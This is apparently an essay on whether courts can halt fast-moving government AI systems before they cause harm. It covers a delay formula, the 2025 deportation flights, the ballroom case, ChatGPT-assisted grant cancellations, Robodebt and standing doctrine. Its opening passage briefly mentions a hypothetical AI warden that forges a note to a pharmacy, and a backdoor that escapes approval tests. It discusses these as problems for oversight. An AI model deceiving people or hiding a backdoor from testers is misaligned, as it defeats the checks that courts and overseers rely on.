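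O'Keefe would create an office in Congress to examine proposed systems, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties and secure facilities for classified systems. The office could run its own tests and question the executive branch's tests. Hernandez Delgado wants monitoring to continue after deployment, with ways to restrict an agent that starts to misbehave. A court could use findings from the office or the monitoring. The court could also have an expert confirm that the agency is running the version the testers approved, which would expose a substitution but not a backdoor already present during the tests.

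For some court orders, the judge may not need to trust the agent. A simple separate program, like the one in the benefits example, could block any command to stop the plaintiffs' payments, and an expert could read its code line by line. This works when every harmful act must pass through one narrow channel. The AI warden, however, did its damage with a forged note that looked like any other message to the pharmacy. A program able to recognise that forgery would be almost as hard to check as the warden.

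## Can a court act before the harm is done?

The number of people an unlawful programme harms before a court stops it depends on how fast the programme runs and how long the stop takes:

people harmed = rate of action × (time to detect + time to file + time to rule + time to comply)

The result cannot exceed the number of people the programme covers. Once it reaches that number, a court order comes too late to protect anyone.

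Suppose a benefits agency tells its AI agents to cancel 500,000 payments without the legally required hearings, and the agents cancel 100 a minute. A legal-aid office needs three days to notice the pattern and two more to find a plaintiff and file. The judge rules in a day and a half, and officials comply half a day later, so the order takes effect after seven days. The agents finish in about three and a half days, before the lawyers have filed, so the order comes too late to prevent any of the cancellations.

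A hundred caseworkers who each cancelled 20 payments a day would need 250 working days to cancel the same 500,000 payments. After seven days, five of them working days, they would have cancelled 10,000, and the order would protect the other 490,000 people.

A somewhat faster court might make no difference. If everyone involved worked twice as fast, the order would take effect after 84 hours, just after the agents had finished. Once the delay is below 83 hours, each further hour saved protects another 6,000 people. An order that took effect after one day would protect 356,000.

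### Notice, and harm that a court can undo

Now suppose the agency has to give each person ten days' written notice. Its agents can still write all the letters in 83 hours, but no payment stops until day ten, so an order on day seven protects everyone. If the order came on day eleven, 144,000 people would already have lost their payments, and by the middle of day fourteen everyone would have.

Notice also lets people find out about the cancellation sooner, from a letter rather than an empty bank account. However, some of the ten days will pass while the letter is in the post. An agency willing to skip a required hearing may also skip the notice, which is one reason to build the waiting period into the software.

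The formula counts every cancellation equally, although some harms are much easier to undo than others. A judge who rules on day seven can still order the agency to restore the payments. If the agency kept its old records, the agents could restore all 500,000 in another 83 hours. Many recipients would get their money late but before the rent was due. Others would already have missed a payment, and a few might have lost their homes. A court has no comparable way to undo a beating in prison or the demolition of a historic building.

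In the following four cases the government acted before the courts could stop it. Only one of them involved a modern AI system.

### The deportation flights of March 2025

Before the Supreme Court's overnight order in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, an attempt on Saturday, 15 March 2025 to stop deportations under the Alien Enemies Act had failed. The timeline below, in Eastern time, comes from *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia relied partly on flight-tracking data.

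- **1:12 a.m.** Five Venezuelan detainees sue in Washington. President Trump has apparently signed the proclamation invoking the Act but has not published it.
- **9:40 a.m.** Judge James Boasberg, who has not yet heard from the government, forbids it to deport the five for 14 days. Officials take several of them off planes.
- **10:15 a.m.** Their lawyers ask him to protect everyone in the same position. The government wants to wait until Monday, but he sets a hearing for 5:00 p.m.
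- **3:53 p.m.** The White House publishes the proclamation.
- **5:22 p.m.** Boasberg pauses the hearing so that the government's lawyer can find out whether any deportations are under way.
- **About 5:25 and 5:45 p.m.** Two planes leave Harlingen, Texas.
- **About 6:45 p.m.** Boasberg extends his order to the whole class and tells the government's lawyer that anyone in the air must come back.
- **7:25 p.m.** He issues a written order against "removing" members of the class. It does not repeat the instruction about planes.
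- **7:37 and 8:10 p.m.** The planes land in Honduras, where they wait for several hours.
- **Shortly after midnight.** They land in El Salvador, and most of the passengers go to a maximum-security prison.

A White House official said that the government had deported 137 people under the Act.

The lawyers detected the threat remarkably early and sued more than 14 hours before the proclamation became public. The judge was also quick, issuing his first order eight and a half hours after the filing, but in that time the agents in the benefits example would have cancelled about 51,000 payments, roughly a tenth of the total.

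The judge was slower to protect the rest of the class because he wanted to hear the government's side, and the planes left during an adjournment he had allowed so that its lawyer could make inquiries. If he had ordered a brief freeze covering everyone that morning, it would have come six hours before the flights. When a judge suspects that the government is trying to act before the court can rule, it may be safer to order a freeze first and hold the hearing afterwards. In the benefits example, another 3,800 people would lose their payments during a 38-minute adjournment like this one.

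Even so, the passengers did not reach El Salvador until more than five hours after Boasberg ordered their return. Bringing people back was possible. According to sworn statements, the government flew eight women and a Nicaraguan man back to the United States because Salvadoran officials would not accept them. The planes had left US airspace before the judge spoke, and the government says it complied because it reads the written order as covering only removal from the country.

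Erez Reuveni, a former Justice Department lawyer, gave Congress a different account, which Litman (2026) describes in *Crucial Hearing on Team Trump's Contempt for the Rule of Law*. Reuveni said that a senior official, Emil Bove, had told colleagues the day before that the planes would leave "no matter what". According to Reuveni, Bove also said, in cruder words, that the department might have to defy the courts. Bove told the Senate he could not recall those words. Litman signed a brief supporting Boasberg.

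### Eighteen months of contempt proceedings

The Supreme Court cancelled Boasberg's order on 7 April 2025 because the detainees should have filed a different kind of claim, in Texas. On 16 April, Boasberg still found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt. He reasoned that people have to obey a court order until a court reverses it, even if the order turns out to be legally wrong.

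An appeals panel threw out that finding. The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case on 14 November, but several of its judges wrote that Boasberg could resume his inquiry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Contempt Probe Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight*. The government then named Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary at the time, as the official who had decided to hand over the passengers. Boasberg called two government lawyers, including Reuveni, to testify about that decision, but a panel halted the hearings on 12 December.

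In April 2026 the panel ordered the judge to end the inquiry altogether. Judge Rao (2026) wrote in *In re Donald J. Trump* that the judge's written order "said nothing about transferring custody" and was therefore too unclear to support a criminal charge. She also thought he was intruding on executive decisions about national security. The full court threw out the panel's ruling on 22 June (Eakin 2026, *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*).

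On 29 September, eighteen months after the flights, the full court heard three hours of argument about whether Boasberg could ask what had happened. It did not say when it would rule. Many of the questions were sceptical of the government, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026).

Lawyers for the deported men say that guards beat the men regularly during their four months in the prison and shot at them with rubber bullets. In *Nken v. Holder*, the Supreme Court relied on deported people's chance to return if they win their cases, but that chance is little help to someone locked up by a foreign government. Boasberg has also ordered the government to help bring deportees back, and the government was still fighting that order on appeal in late September, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Judges Clash Over Fate Of Deported Venezuelans*.

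Officials, not an AI system, chose the passengers in *J.G.G.* and decided to hand them over. The case is still relevant because the final delay in the formula, the time officials take to comply, cancelled out all the time the lawyers and the judge had saved by working fast. Contempt proceedings can punish officials later for not complying, but will rarely be quick enough to protect the victims.

### The White House ballroom

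The ballroom case involved no AI either, and it moved far more slowly. The dates come mainly from the Supreme Court's *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026).

- **October 2025.** The government starts demolishing the East Wing of the White House to make room for a ballroom.
- **12 December 2025.** The National Trust for Historic Preservation sues.
- **5 March 2026.** The Trust asks for a preliminary injunction against the new building.
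- **31 March.** A district judge grants it, with exceptions for underground work and security.
- **17 April.** The D.C. Circuit stays the injunction while it considers the appeal.
- **7 August.** The D.C. Circuit upholds the injunction but leaves the stay in place for two more weeks.
- **21 August.** Chief Justice Roberts adds an administrative stay.
- **31 August.** The Supreme Court votes 5–4 to let construction continue, because the Trust probably lacks standing.

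The injunction was in force for at most 17 of the 262 days between the lawsuit and the Supreme Court's decision. Three of the four court orders that affected construction in that period were stays or extensions of a stay. Each stay may have been reasonable, since judges need time to read the arguments, but the builders kept working while the stays were in force.

The demolition was over when the Trust asked for an injunction. Appeals judges Millett and Garcia (2026), in *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service*, say it took three days in October, whereas the Supreme Court says the government completed it in December. Either way, the Trust could challenge only the replacement, a ballroom that the government accepted would permanently harm the historic site.

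Delay also gave the government a better legal argument. The government told the Supreme Court that a freeze would leave a half-finished structure that might be hard to secure, and the majority counted this among the harms of stopping. The government could not have made that argument if a judge had stopped the work before it began. An agency that had come to depend on its AI agents could similarly argue that stopping them would cause harm.

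At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Millett asked whether "nothing can be done" if the government moved very quickly to bulldoze the Statue of Liberty. The government's lawyer, Yaakov Roth, replied, "I think that's right, yes," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Justice Jackson, dissenting in a case about mail-in voting, described a "Catch-Me-If-You-Can approach" to carrying out the president's policies. In response to the charge that the government was racing the courts, Solicitor General Sauer said it was racing to outrun security threats. If he is right, a pause would also have caused harm, and the majority gave that harm considerable weight.

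### Grants that the government ended with ChatGPT's help

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) pays for research, museums and documentaries. In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Judge McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, calls this the largest mass termination in the agency's history. Scholarly groups sued in May 2025. In her final ruling on 7 May 2026, 13 months after the grants ended, McMahon held that the terminations were unconstitutional.

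This case did involve AI. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) put descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The chatbot flagged a whaling museum that wanted to offer an "inclusive" experience and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, because the event had affected Black civil rights. DOGE adopted the answers wholesale, Ascher writes.

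The government argued that the chatbot's output had only provided context. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the test, and she held that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes." An agency that follows an AI system's reasons without checking them will find it hard to blame the software.

People, not ChatGPT, decided to end the grants and sent the notices. A president who did not care about reasons could have cancelled 1,400 grants by form letter in 1995. ChatGPT made it quick to produce a reason for each cancellation. At half an hour per file, two people would have needed almost nine weeks to read all the files, and in that time the recipients or a sceptical colleague might have found out.

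Much of the harm was financial, so McMahon could still repair part of it. She ordered the agency to reinstate the grants and barred it from spending the money elsewhere, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's summary. Without that bar, the recipients might have won the case and found the money already spent. But the order could not make up the lost year for a museum that had cancelled an exhibition or a researcher who had taken another job.

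The AI also left unusually good evidence. Ascher points out that plaintiffs in constitutional cases rarely find such open proof of discrimination, because officials seldom write it down. A saved prompt could help a plaintiff show that she is likely to win if she gets it in the first days of the case rather than after months of document requests.

### Robodebt

Australia's robodebt scheme used automation, but its central calculation was simple arithmetic rather than what most people now mean by AI. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the system could treat the difference as evidence of a debt.

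Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and correctly reported no income for the second half. The system would average her earnings over the full year, to A$1,000 a fortnight, and treat her as having hidden that amount in every fortnight she was out of work. She would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

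- **2016.** The government expands the scheme and automates most of the process.
- **2017.** Terry Carney, a member of an administrative tribunal, finds that averaging alone cannot prove a debt. The government does not appeal, and continues the scheme.
- **November 2019.** The government stops raising debts from averaging alone. On 27 November the Federal Court sets aside the debt of one recipient, Deanna Amato, as Perez notes.
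- **May 2020.** The government promises to repay about A$721 million.
- **July 2023.** A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, publishes its report.

Robodebt was hard to stop because people fought their debts one at a time. Carney could rule on the debt in front of him but could not halt the scheme, and his decisions were unpublished, so other recipients could not easily use them. The speed at which robodebt issued notices does not explain the failure, since a court had more than three years to stop the scheme. The victims also knew about their debts, because the government sent them letters demanding money.

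In the formula, the time to rule must mean the time to get a ruling that covers the whole programme, because an agency can quickly lose dozens of individual cases and still apply the programme to everyone else. This is a particular danger in the United States after *Trump v. CASA*.

Even an error about money can cause harm that a refund cannot repair. The government repaid the money, but the royal commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

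### How often courts stop harmful AI

These four cases are weak evidence of how often courts succeed, because in each one the government moved first. Perez's broader study uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, as it stood in May 2026. Perez set aside 80 incidents to develop the method, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the remaining 1,400. Perez dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

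Somebody or something stopped the AI system in 241 of them:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company or organisation responsible | 76 |
| A government agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Courts thus account for about 17 percent of the stops and 3 percent of all the incidents. Even these figures may overstate how often courts prevented harm, because the study counts the Amato ruling as one of the 41, and that ruling came after the government had stopped raising debts by that method.

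Few of the incidents resemble the benefits example. Most of the database is deepfakes, defamation, misinformation and biased classification, much of it from private companies or individuals. Perez classifies 28 of the 41 court stops as public-law cases, but that category includes criminal and human-rights law, so 28 is not a count of government systems. The database does include some State AI, such as the facial recognition in the São Paulo metro that a Brazilian court halted in 2022. Nobody stopped COMPAS, a score that American courts used in bail and sentencing decisions, although defendants challenged it.

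The database includes only reported incidents, so it is more likely to include a chatbot that insults its users than a secret government system or a system that was quietly stopped before it did harm. The classifications are also uncertain. In about 80 percent of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system. Perez settled the disagreements under rules fixed before that stage. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five.

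In 632 of the study's incidents, a stop would have been possible but the means to make it did not exist. Nobody had the legal authority to require a stop in 506 of them, and the technology was missing in the other 126. Perez warns that this split depends heavily on treating deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. For AI agents the pattern was reversed, with the technology missing in 30 of 35 incidents. Those incidents are few and mostly involve vehicles and robots, but a court order to stop a government's AI agents would be useless if the agency had no reliable way to switch them off.

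### Could AI tools make the courts faster?

Lawyers and judges can use AI too. The table takes the seven-day delay in the benefits example and applies optimistic guesses about how much time this might save.

| Stage | Without AI tools | With AI tools | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 72 hours | 24 hours | People have to notice a missing payment and report it |
| Filing | 48 hours | 3 hours | A real plaintiff has to swear to the facts |
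| Ruling | 36 hours | 12 hours | The judge has to read the case and usually hear the government |
| Compliance | 12 hours | 1 hour | Officials have to carry out the order |
| Total | 168 hours | 40 hours | |

After 40 hours the agents would have cancelled 240,000 payments, so the order would still protect 260,000 people, while the slower order would protect nobody. Each saving depends on conditions that AI cannot supply.

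Detection is probably the hardest stage to shorten. Perez makes the general point that a faster judge does not reduce the time needed to detect a threat. Legal-aid offices could pool their calls, and an AI tool could detect that 40 people in 12 cities had described the same cancellation that morning, but it could work only with what people reported. The law could help by requiring agencies to publish daily totals. If an agency normally cancelled 2,000 payments a day and its agents cancelled 144,000 in one day, a very simple program could raise the alarm that evening.

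AI could save a larger share of the time at the filing stage. An agent can search for precedents, compare the agency's action with the statute and draft the complaint while a lawyer interviews the plaintiff. The lawyer still has to check the result, because language models have invented cases that lawyers then cited to judges. A false citation in an emergency motion could waste more time than the tool saved. Easier filing could also slow the courts down. If 1 percent of the 500,000 recipients used AI to file their own lawsuits, judges would have 5,000 cases to sort through instead of one class action.

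At the ruling stage, an AI tool could summarise the record, check the agency's figures or draft a precise order for the judge to correct. It would have saved little time on the day of the deportation flights, when Boasberg was mostly waiting for a hearing and for facts that the government's lawyer did not provide. It might save more time on appeal. The D.C. Circuit took two months after the June argument to issue its ballroom ruling, which runs to 136 pages with the dissent.

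Compliance with a court order depends on whether officials are willing to obey it. Software could apply a clear order within minutes, but it would not have brought back the planes if the officials in charge believed, or claimed to believe, that the order did not cover them.

The government can also use AI to work faster. Its lawyers could have an application for a stay ready before the judge ruled, and the agency could run more agents. At 1,000 cancellations a minute, the programme would finish in 8 hours and 20 minutes, just before a judge as fast as Boasberg was that morning could issue a first order. A response that took 40 hours would again come too late to protect anyone.

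A limit on the agency's speed avoids this weakness. If Congress capped cancellations at 5,000 a day, the agents would have cancelled 35,000 payments by the seventh day, and an order that day from an ordinary court working at its usual pace would protect the other 465,000 people. The agency would need 100 days to cancel all 500,000 payments under that cap, so Congress would have to decide how much overpayment to accept in exchange for this protection.

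## Who can sue before the harm happens?

A notice period or a cap on an agency's speed is useful only if someone can sue in the time it provides. A woman whose benefits have stopped can sue. If she sues a week before they stop, the government will argue that she has not been harmed and may never be. Defenders of judicial restraint such as Bray see this objection as a proper limit on judges. But accepting it can leave nobody able to challenge an unlawful AI programme until the government has carried out most of it.

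The Supreme Court set out the modern test for standing in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The plaintiff's injury must be real, personal and either present or imminent. It must result from the defendant's conduct, and a court order must be likely to prevent or repair it.

Two members of an environmental group had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka. They said that US-funded projects threatened the crocodiles, elephants and leopards they hoped to see when they returned, but neither had set a date for returning. Justice Scalia held that "some day" intentions were not enough to sue, and Justice Kennedy suggested that buying a plane ticket might have been enough.

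A plaintiff needs more proof as a case goes on. She needs only plausible allegations to survive an early motion to dismiss, but to win a preliminary injunction she must clearly show that she will probably establish standing. Someone trying to stop a fast AI programme therefore needs good evidence in the first days, when she has the least evidence.

### A flag that nobody has acted on

*A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) points out that people often do not know that an algorithm was used in a decision about them. A rejected job applicant sees only the rejection. To sue, she would have to show that she lost the opportunity because of a flawed system, which requires expertise and access to the model and its data.

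Metcalf and colleagues also observe that a model learns from records about a whole population, so a flaw may affect everyone in a group, but courts require an individual who has been injured. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a facial recognition system matched his licence photo to a shoplifter. He could sue because the police had arrested him, but other Black residents who faced a higher risk of a false match could not have sued over that risk alone.

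A wrong label in a database may not count as an injury either, as *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows. The credit bureau TransUnion sold a service that compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report called him a possible match. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert, but TransUnion had sent businesses reports about only 1,853 of them during the period the case covered. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the other 6,332 could not collect damages for the misleading alerts. Justice Kavanaugh compared those alerts to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

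If a government system mislabelled the same number of people, the 6,332 whom officials had not yet acted against would gain most from an early order. *TransUnion* does not rule out such an order, because the case concerned damages and Kavanaugh said that someone facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm could seek an injunction. A woman with a false fraud flag could ask a judge to stop the agency from using it, but only if she knew about the flag and could show that officials were about to act on it.

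### Proving that you will be next

In 1976 Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light and choked him until he passed out. He sued for damages and asked a judge to ban chokeholds except when officers faced deadly force. In *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held, 5–4, that he could seek damages but not the ban, because he could not show that the police would choke him again. He would have had to show that he was likely to encounter the police again, and either that officers choked everyone they encountered or that the city had ordered or authorised them to do so. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that nobody could ever meet this test, although at least 16 people had died after police chokeholds.

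Under *Lyons*, Williams might have won money from Detroit but been unable to make the police change their methods. In a 2024 settlement, he got money and the police also agreed not to arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition match.

Some challengers to State AI could meet the *Lyons* test more easily than Lyons could. If an agency tells its agents to cancel the payments of everyone whose details differ between two databases, it has ordered the conduct, and the agents will apply the order to every file. A recipient who knows that her details differ can show that her payments will be cancelled. It is much harder for someone to show that she will be investigated if the agency investigates the 2 percent of people with the highest risk scores and keeps the scores and formula secret.

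*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) is the main obstacle for people who fear secret surveillance. Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged Section 702 of FISA on the day it became law. Their work involved calls and emails with people abroad whom the government probably wanted to monitor. Justice Alito, writing for five justices, said that the harm they feared depended on a chain of assumptions:

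1. The government would target the foreigners they talked to.
2. It would do so under Section 702 and not under some other power.
3. The FISA court would approve the surveillance.
4. The government would succeed in intercepting the foreigners' communications.
5. The plaintiffs would be on the calls or emails it intercepted.

None of these five is far-fetched, but if each were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, all five would come true only about a third of the time. Alito required an injury that was "certainly impending", although he noted that some earlier cases had asked only for a substantial risk. Some plaintiffs had flown abroad to talk in person and argued that the expense was itself an injury. Alito answered that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never come. Justice Breyer, for the four dissenters, thought it very likely that the government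 would intercept at least some of the conversations, given its motives and technical capacity.

Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, tried to avoid relying on a chain of assumptions by pointing to the volume of its communications. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*, it said that it took part in more than a trillion internet communications a year, that these crossed the US border at a small number of points, and that the agency monitored at least one of those points. A judge dismissed the case in October 2015 because the harm was too speculative. An appeals court revived Wikimedia's claim in 2017, but government secrecy later ended it.

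AI could remove some of these assumptions. Human analysts can't read everyone's posts, so a plaintiff has to guess whether they chose hers. If a system reads every post by every visa holder, any visa holder who posts can be confident that it has read hers. She would still have to show that this harmed her.

### When somebody else makes the final decision

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms such as Facebook to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that they lacked standing to seek an injunction. Justice Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before officials contacted them. A plaintiff had to connect a particular platform's treatment of her posts to pressure from a particular official, and show that this would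 probably happen again soon.

The immigration tools described earlier raise a similar problem. A contractor may find a person's address, a program may rank that person, and an officer may then decide to make the arrest. If the person challenges the ranking, the government can say that the officer would have made the arrest anyway. The officer's independence matters less than the platforms' did in *Murthy*, because the officer also works for the government. But to have a judge shut down the ranking system, the person must still show that it affects whether they are arrested.

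Good records could prove that the system's ranking drove the arrests. If officers acted on 95 percent of the top-ranked cases and only 5 percent of the rest, a judge could reasonably draw that conclusion. The Supreme Court accepted that kind of inference in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), when it let states challenge a citizenship question on the census because some households would predictably not respond, even though each household made its own choice.

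### Harm that everyone shares

Courts will not hear a plaintiff whose only complaint is that the government is breaking the law. They can hear people who share an injury with millions of others, as long as each plaintiff suffers it. If an agency unlawfully cancels payments to 500,000 people, each of them can sue, but a taxpayer who merely objects to the programme can't.

Statistics may not be enough to show that a shared risk amounts to a personal injury. Suppose 1,000 members of a disability charity receive benefits, and tests show that the agency's AI will wrongly cancel 1 percent of payments. Each member has a 1 percent chance of losing her payment, but if the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one member will lose hers is more than 99.99 percent. The charity still probably could not sue on that basis. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected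 the argument that an environmental group was so large that the government's action must harm some of its members, and required the group to identify at least one who would be harmed.

The rule that a group must identify a member who will be harmed suits a dispute over a forest, where the group can find a member who hikes there. When an AI system makes unpredictable mistakes, a charity may know almost exactly how many of its members will be hurt but cannot know which ones until it happens.

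### The White House ballroom ruling

On 31 August 2026 the Supreme Court let construction of the White House ballroom continue, in an emergency ruling that also considered who could challenge the project. The National Trust for Historic Preservation relied on one member, Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian who lives in Washington and expected to visit the area around the White House about once a month. She said the new building's size would spoil her enjoyment of a historic place.

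The majority, in an unsigned opinion, treated this as "mere offense, disagreement, or distaste", which does not give anyone standing. The justices reasoned that almost every government project offends somebody, so accepting her claim would let almost anyone challenge almost anything. They accepted that environmental plaintiffs had won standing before, but said those plaintiffs had lost more than a view. In one case, pollution had stopped the plaintiffs from fishing and swimming in a river.

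The Trust pointed out that *Lujan* had recognised a desire to look at an animal as a legitimate interest. The majority answered that a plaintiff must also show a concrete and personal injury to that interest. Hoagland's expertise did not establish standing, which does not depend on how much someone cares about a subject.

The majority then compared the harms. In the government's favour, they counted their view that the district judge had probably exceeded constitutional authority by issuing an injunction for a plaintiff without standing. They also relied on statements from the heads of the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. The secretary of the Army said that the ballroom's height and mass were crucial to protecting a military installation underneath. The only harm the majority saw on the other side was one person's offence at a building.

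Chief Justice Roberts dissented with Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson. He thought the ballroom was probably illegal, because a statute forbids new buildings on federal parkland in Washington without Congress's express authority. The government had pointed to a law under which Congress had provided about $2.5 million that year for maintenance at the president's residence. Roberts doubted that that law authorised a project funded by hundreds of millions of dollars in private donations.

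On standing, he argued that Hoagland had lost something specific, her enjoyment of a historic building she regularly visited. People can enjoy a river by swimming in it, but they mostly enjoy a historic building by looking at it. He wrote that the majority's rule would let people sue if they wanted to look at a crocodile but not if they wanted to look at the White House. He also noted that government lawyers had told the trial judge that the security reasons for the underground work were independent of the ballroom.

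The journalist Molly Roberts (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Ballroom Non-Decision*, calls the majority's distinction between the environmental injuries and Hoagland's circular. In her view, the justices never explained why only the environmental injuries were concrete. Her account fits the earlier cases better, since *Summers* had said that harm to a person's aesthetic interests would suffice for standing. She suggests that the Court may be abandoning aesthetic injury, that it may be keeping it only for nature, or that five justices may simply have wanted to avoid ruling on the ballroom.

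The ruling does not settle which of these is right. The Court said only that the government would probably win on standing, and it took no position on whether the ballroom was legal. If the justices refuse to hear the full case, the stay ends automatically and the injunction takes effect again, although construction may be nearly finished by then. The ruling will still affect other cases, because the Court said in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025) that judges should take its emergency orders into account when deciding similar requests. The law professor Michael Dorf goes further in *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict*, published on Dorf on Law. He thinks the Court now grants emergency relief based on how a majority plans to change the law. If he is right, this ruling indicates how the majority plans to change the law on standing.

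The ballroom ruling is unlikely to stop people who lose money or liberty to a State AI from suing, because their injuries are very different from Hoagland's. It is more likely to stop people who object to the use of AI itself. A judge may see little difference between an asylum seeker who hates the thought of software judging her claim and someone who hates the look of a building. The asylum seeker would have a stronger argument for standing if she said that the software denies her a hearing the law promises, or makes her more likely to lose.

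### The unions' suit over AI monitoring

On 16 October 2025, three unions representing car workers, communications workers and teachers sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security in Manhattan. According to Bloomberg Government's *Unions Sue Over Trump Targeting Visa Holders’ Online Speech* (2025), they claimed that the government was using AI and other automated tools to monitor noncitizens' social media and find people whose views it disliked. The Intercept (2025) noted that nobody outside the government knew exactly which tools it used, although officials had repeatedly said they used AI in the continuous vetting of visa holders.

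A union can sue for its members if at least one of them could sue alone, the case relates to the union's purpose, and the court does not need individual members to take part. The unions' lawyers include the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) describes 23 anonymous members and argues that the programme injures members in four ways:

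- The government singles out their posts because of the opinions in them.
- Officials threaten immigration penalties to silence them.
- Applicants for visas and other benefits have to disclose their accounts and open them to the public.
- Members no longer hear from colleagues who have stopped posting.

The unions also surveyed their members, and 264 of the 320 noncitizens who replied said they had changed what they did on social media because of the programme. People who were already worried may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is weak evidence of how common the fear is. But the unions need only one injured member, and the 23 individual accounts matter more for that than the percentage.

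The government answered that the unions were challenging enforcement that had not happened, and that no member faced an imminent threat. It also denied that there was a single programme, saying the unions had combined public statements, news reports and a few enforcement actions by agencies with different jobs and tools. It said they had not plausibly alleged that officials reviewed the posts of every visa holder, rather than only those of people applying for certain visas or benefits. It added that officials had not used surveillance technology to find the three permanent residents whose cases the unions described.

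If the government is right about those three people, the unions may have trouble proving causation, because the best-known punishments would not be evidence of what the AI monitoring does. EFF replies that the monitoring and the threats are themselves the injury and are already happening. It adds that members renewing their visas will face the same review, so they would have standing even if the court considered only future harm.

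*Laird v. Tatum* (1972) is probably the hardest precedent for the unions. The Army had been collecting information about civilians' political activities, and the Supreme Court held, 5–4, that people could not sue merely because knowing about the surveillance discouraged them from speaking. The unions allege more than that, saying officials have revoked visas and detained people over their opinions and have publicly warned others.

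The unions' April 2026 brief also supports its viewpoint discrimination argument with *Chiles v. Salazar*, a Supreme Court decision from that year about Colorado's limits on what therapists may say to young clients. In early May the unions told the judge that another recent Supreme Court ruling supported their standing, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, which does not name the ruling.

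In October 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case. Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, calls this the unions' first major ruling. The judge had to treat the unions' factual allegations as true at this stage, so they still have to prove that the programme works as they describe. They waited a year for this ruling, and the government has not had to stop the monitoring in the meantime. Even if the unions win, the government may argue that the immigration statute quoted in *Nken v. Holder* forbids a broad injunction. EFF says the statute does not apply to surveillance, and that even if it did, the judge could still declare the programme unlawful.

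### A duty to tell people

The simplest remedy is to tell people when an AI system has affected a decision about them. The White House budget office required federal agencies to do this in 2024, then dropped the general requirement in April 2025. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) notes that the replacement policy kept the inventories of the government's AI systems.

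Gaikwad and colleagues studied 49 AI policy documents from 19 US states, most of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of that state's AI council. Under North Carolina's rules, an agency "shall provide notice" to people whom its use of AI may affect. But the same document says that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the state, so a resident who isn't sent the notice has to rely on the agency's superiors to complain.

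As of September 2026, no known state AI rule in force gave North Carolina residents a specific right to challenge or correct an AI-assisted decision. A nonbinding plan from July recommends that the state start telling benefits applicants about AI by March 2027. Applicants can still use the ordinary appeals process and see their files, but someone who does not know that AI was involved has little reason to ask about it.

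A useful notice would have to say more than "we may use AI". It should arrive before the decision takes effect and give the recipient what a court will ask her for:

- which system the agency used and what it concluded about her;
- what the agency intends to do, and on what date;
- which facts the system relied on, so that she can spot a mistake;
- how many other people are receiving the same notice, so that a lawyer can consider a class action.

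Notice would deal with several of these problems. The person notified would know about the system, she could show that she was next, and the agency would have admitted that the system's output contributed to its decision. Notice would help much less in challenges to covert surveillance, because telling a suspect would defeat the purpose of the surveillance.

### A right to sue, and what *TransUnion* leaves of it

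Congress could also create a right to sue. The Endangered Species Act let "any person" sue over violations, but the Supreme Court held in *Lujan* that plaintiffs still needed a personal injury. Dorf thinks the Court was wrong, because Congress should be able to relax rules he regards as judge-made. He also doubts that courts would face a flood of cases, since Congress has adjusted their jurisdiction before to prevent one.

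Under current law, a statute that let anyone sue over any unlawful State AI would probably fail. *TransUnion* requires a harm that resembles one American courts have traditionally recognised, and the Court said that Congress cannot simply declare something to be an injury. Justice Thomas, who dissented along with the three liberal justices, argued that if a statute gives a right to a particular person, a violation of that right should be enough for that person to sue.

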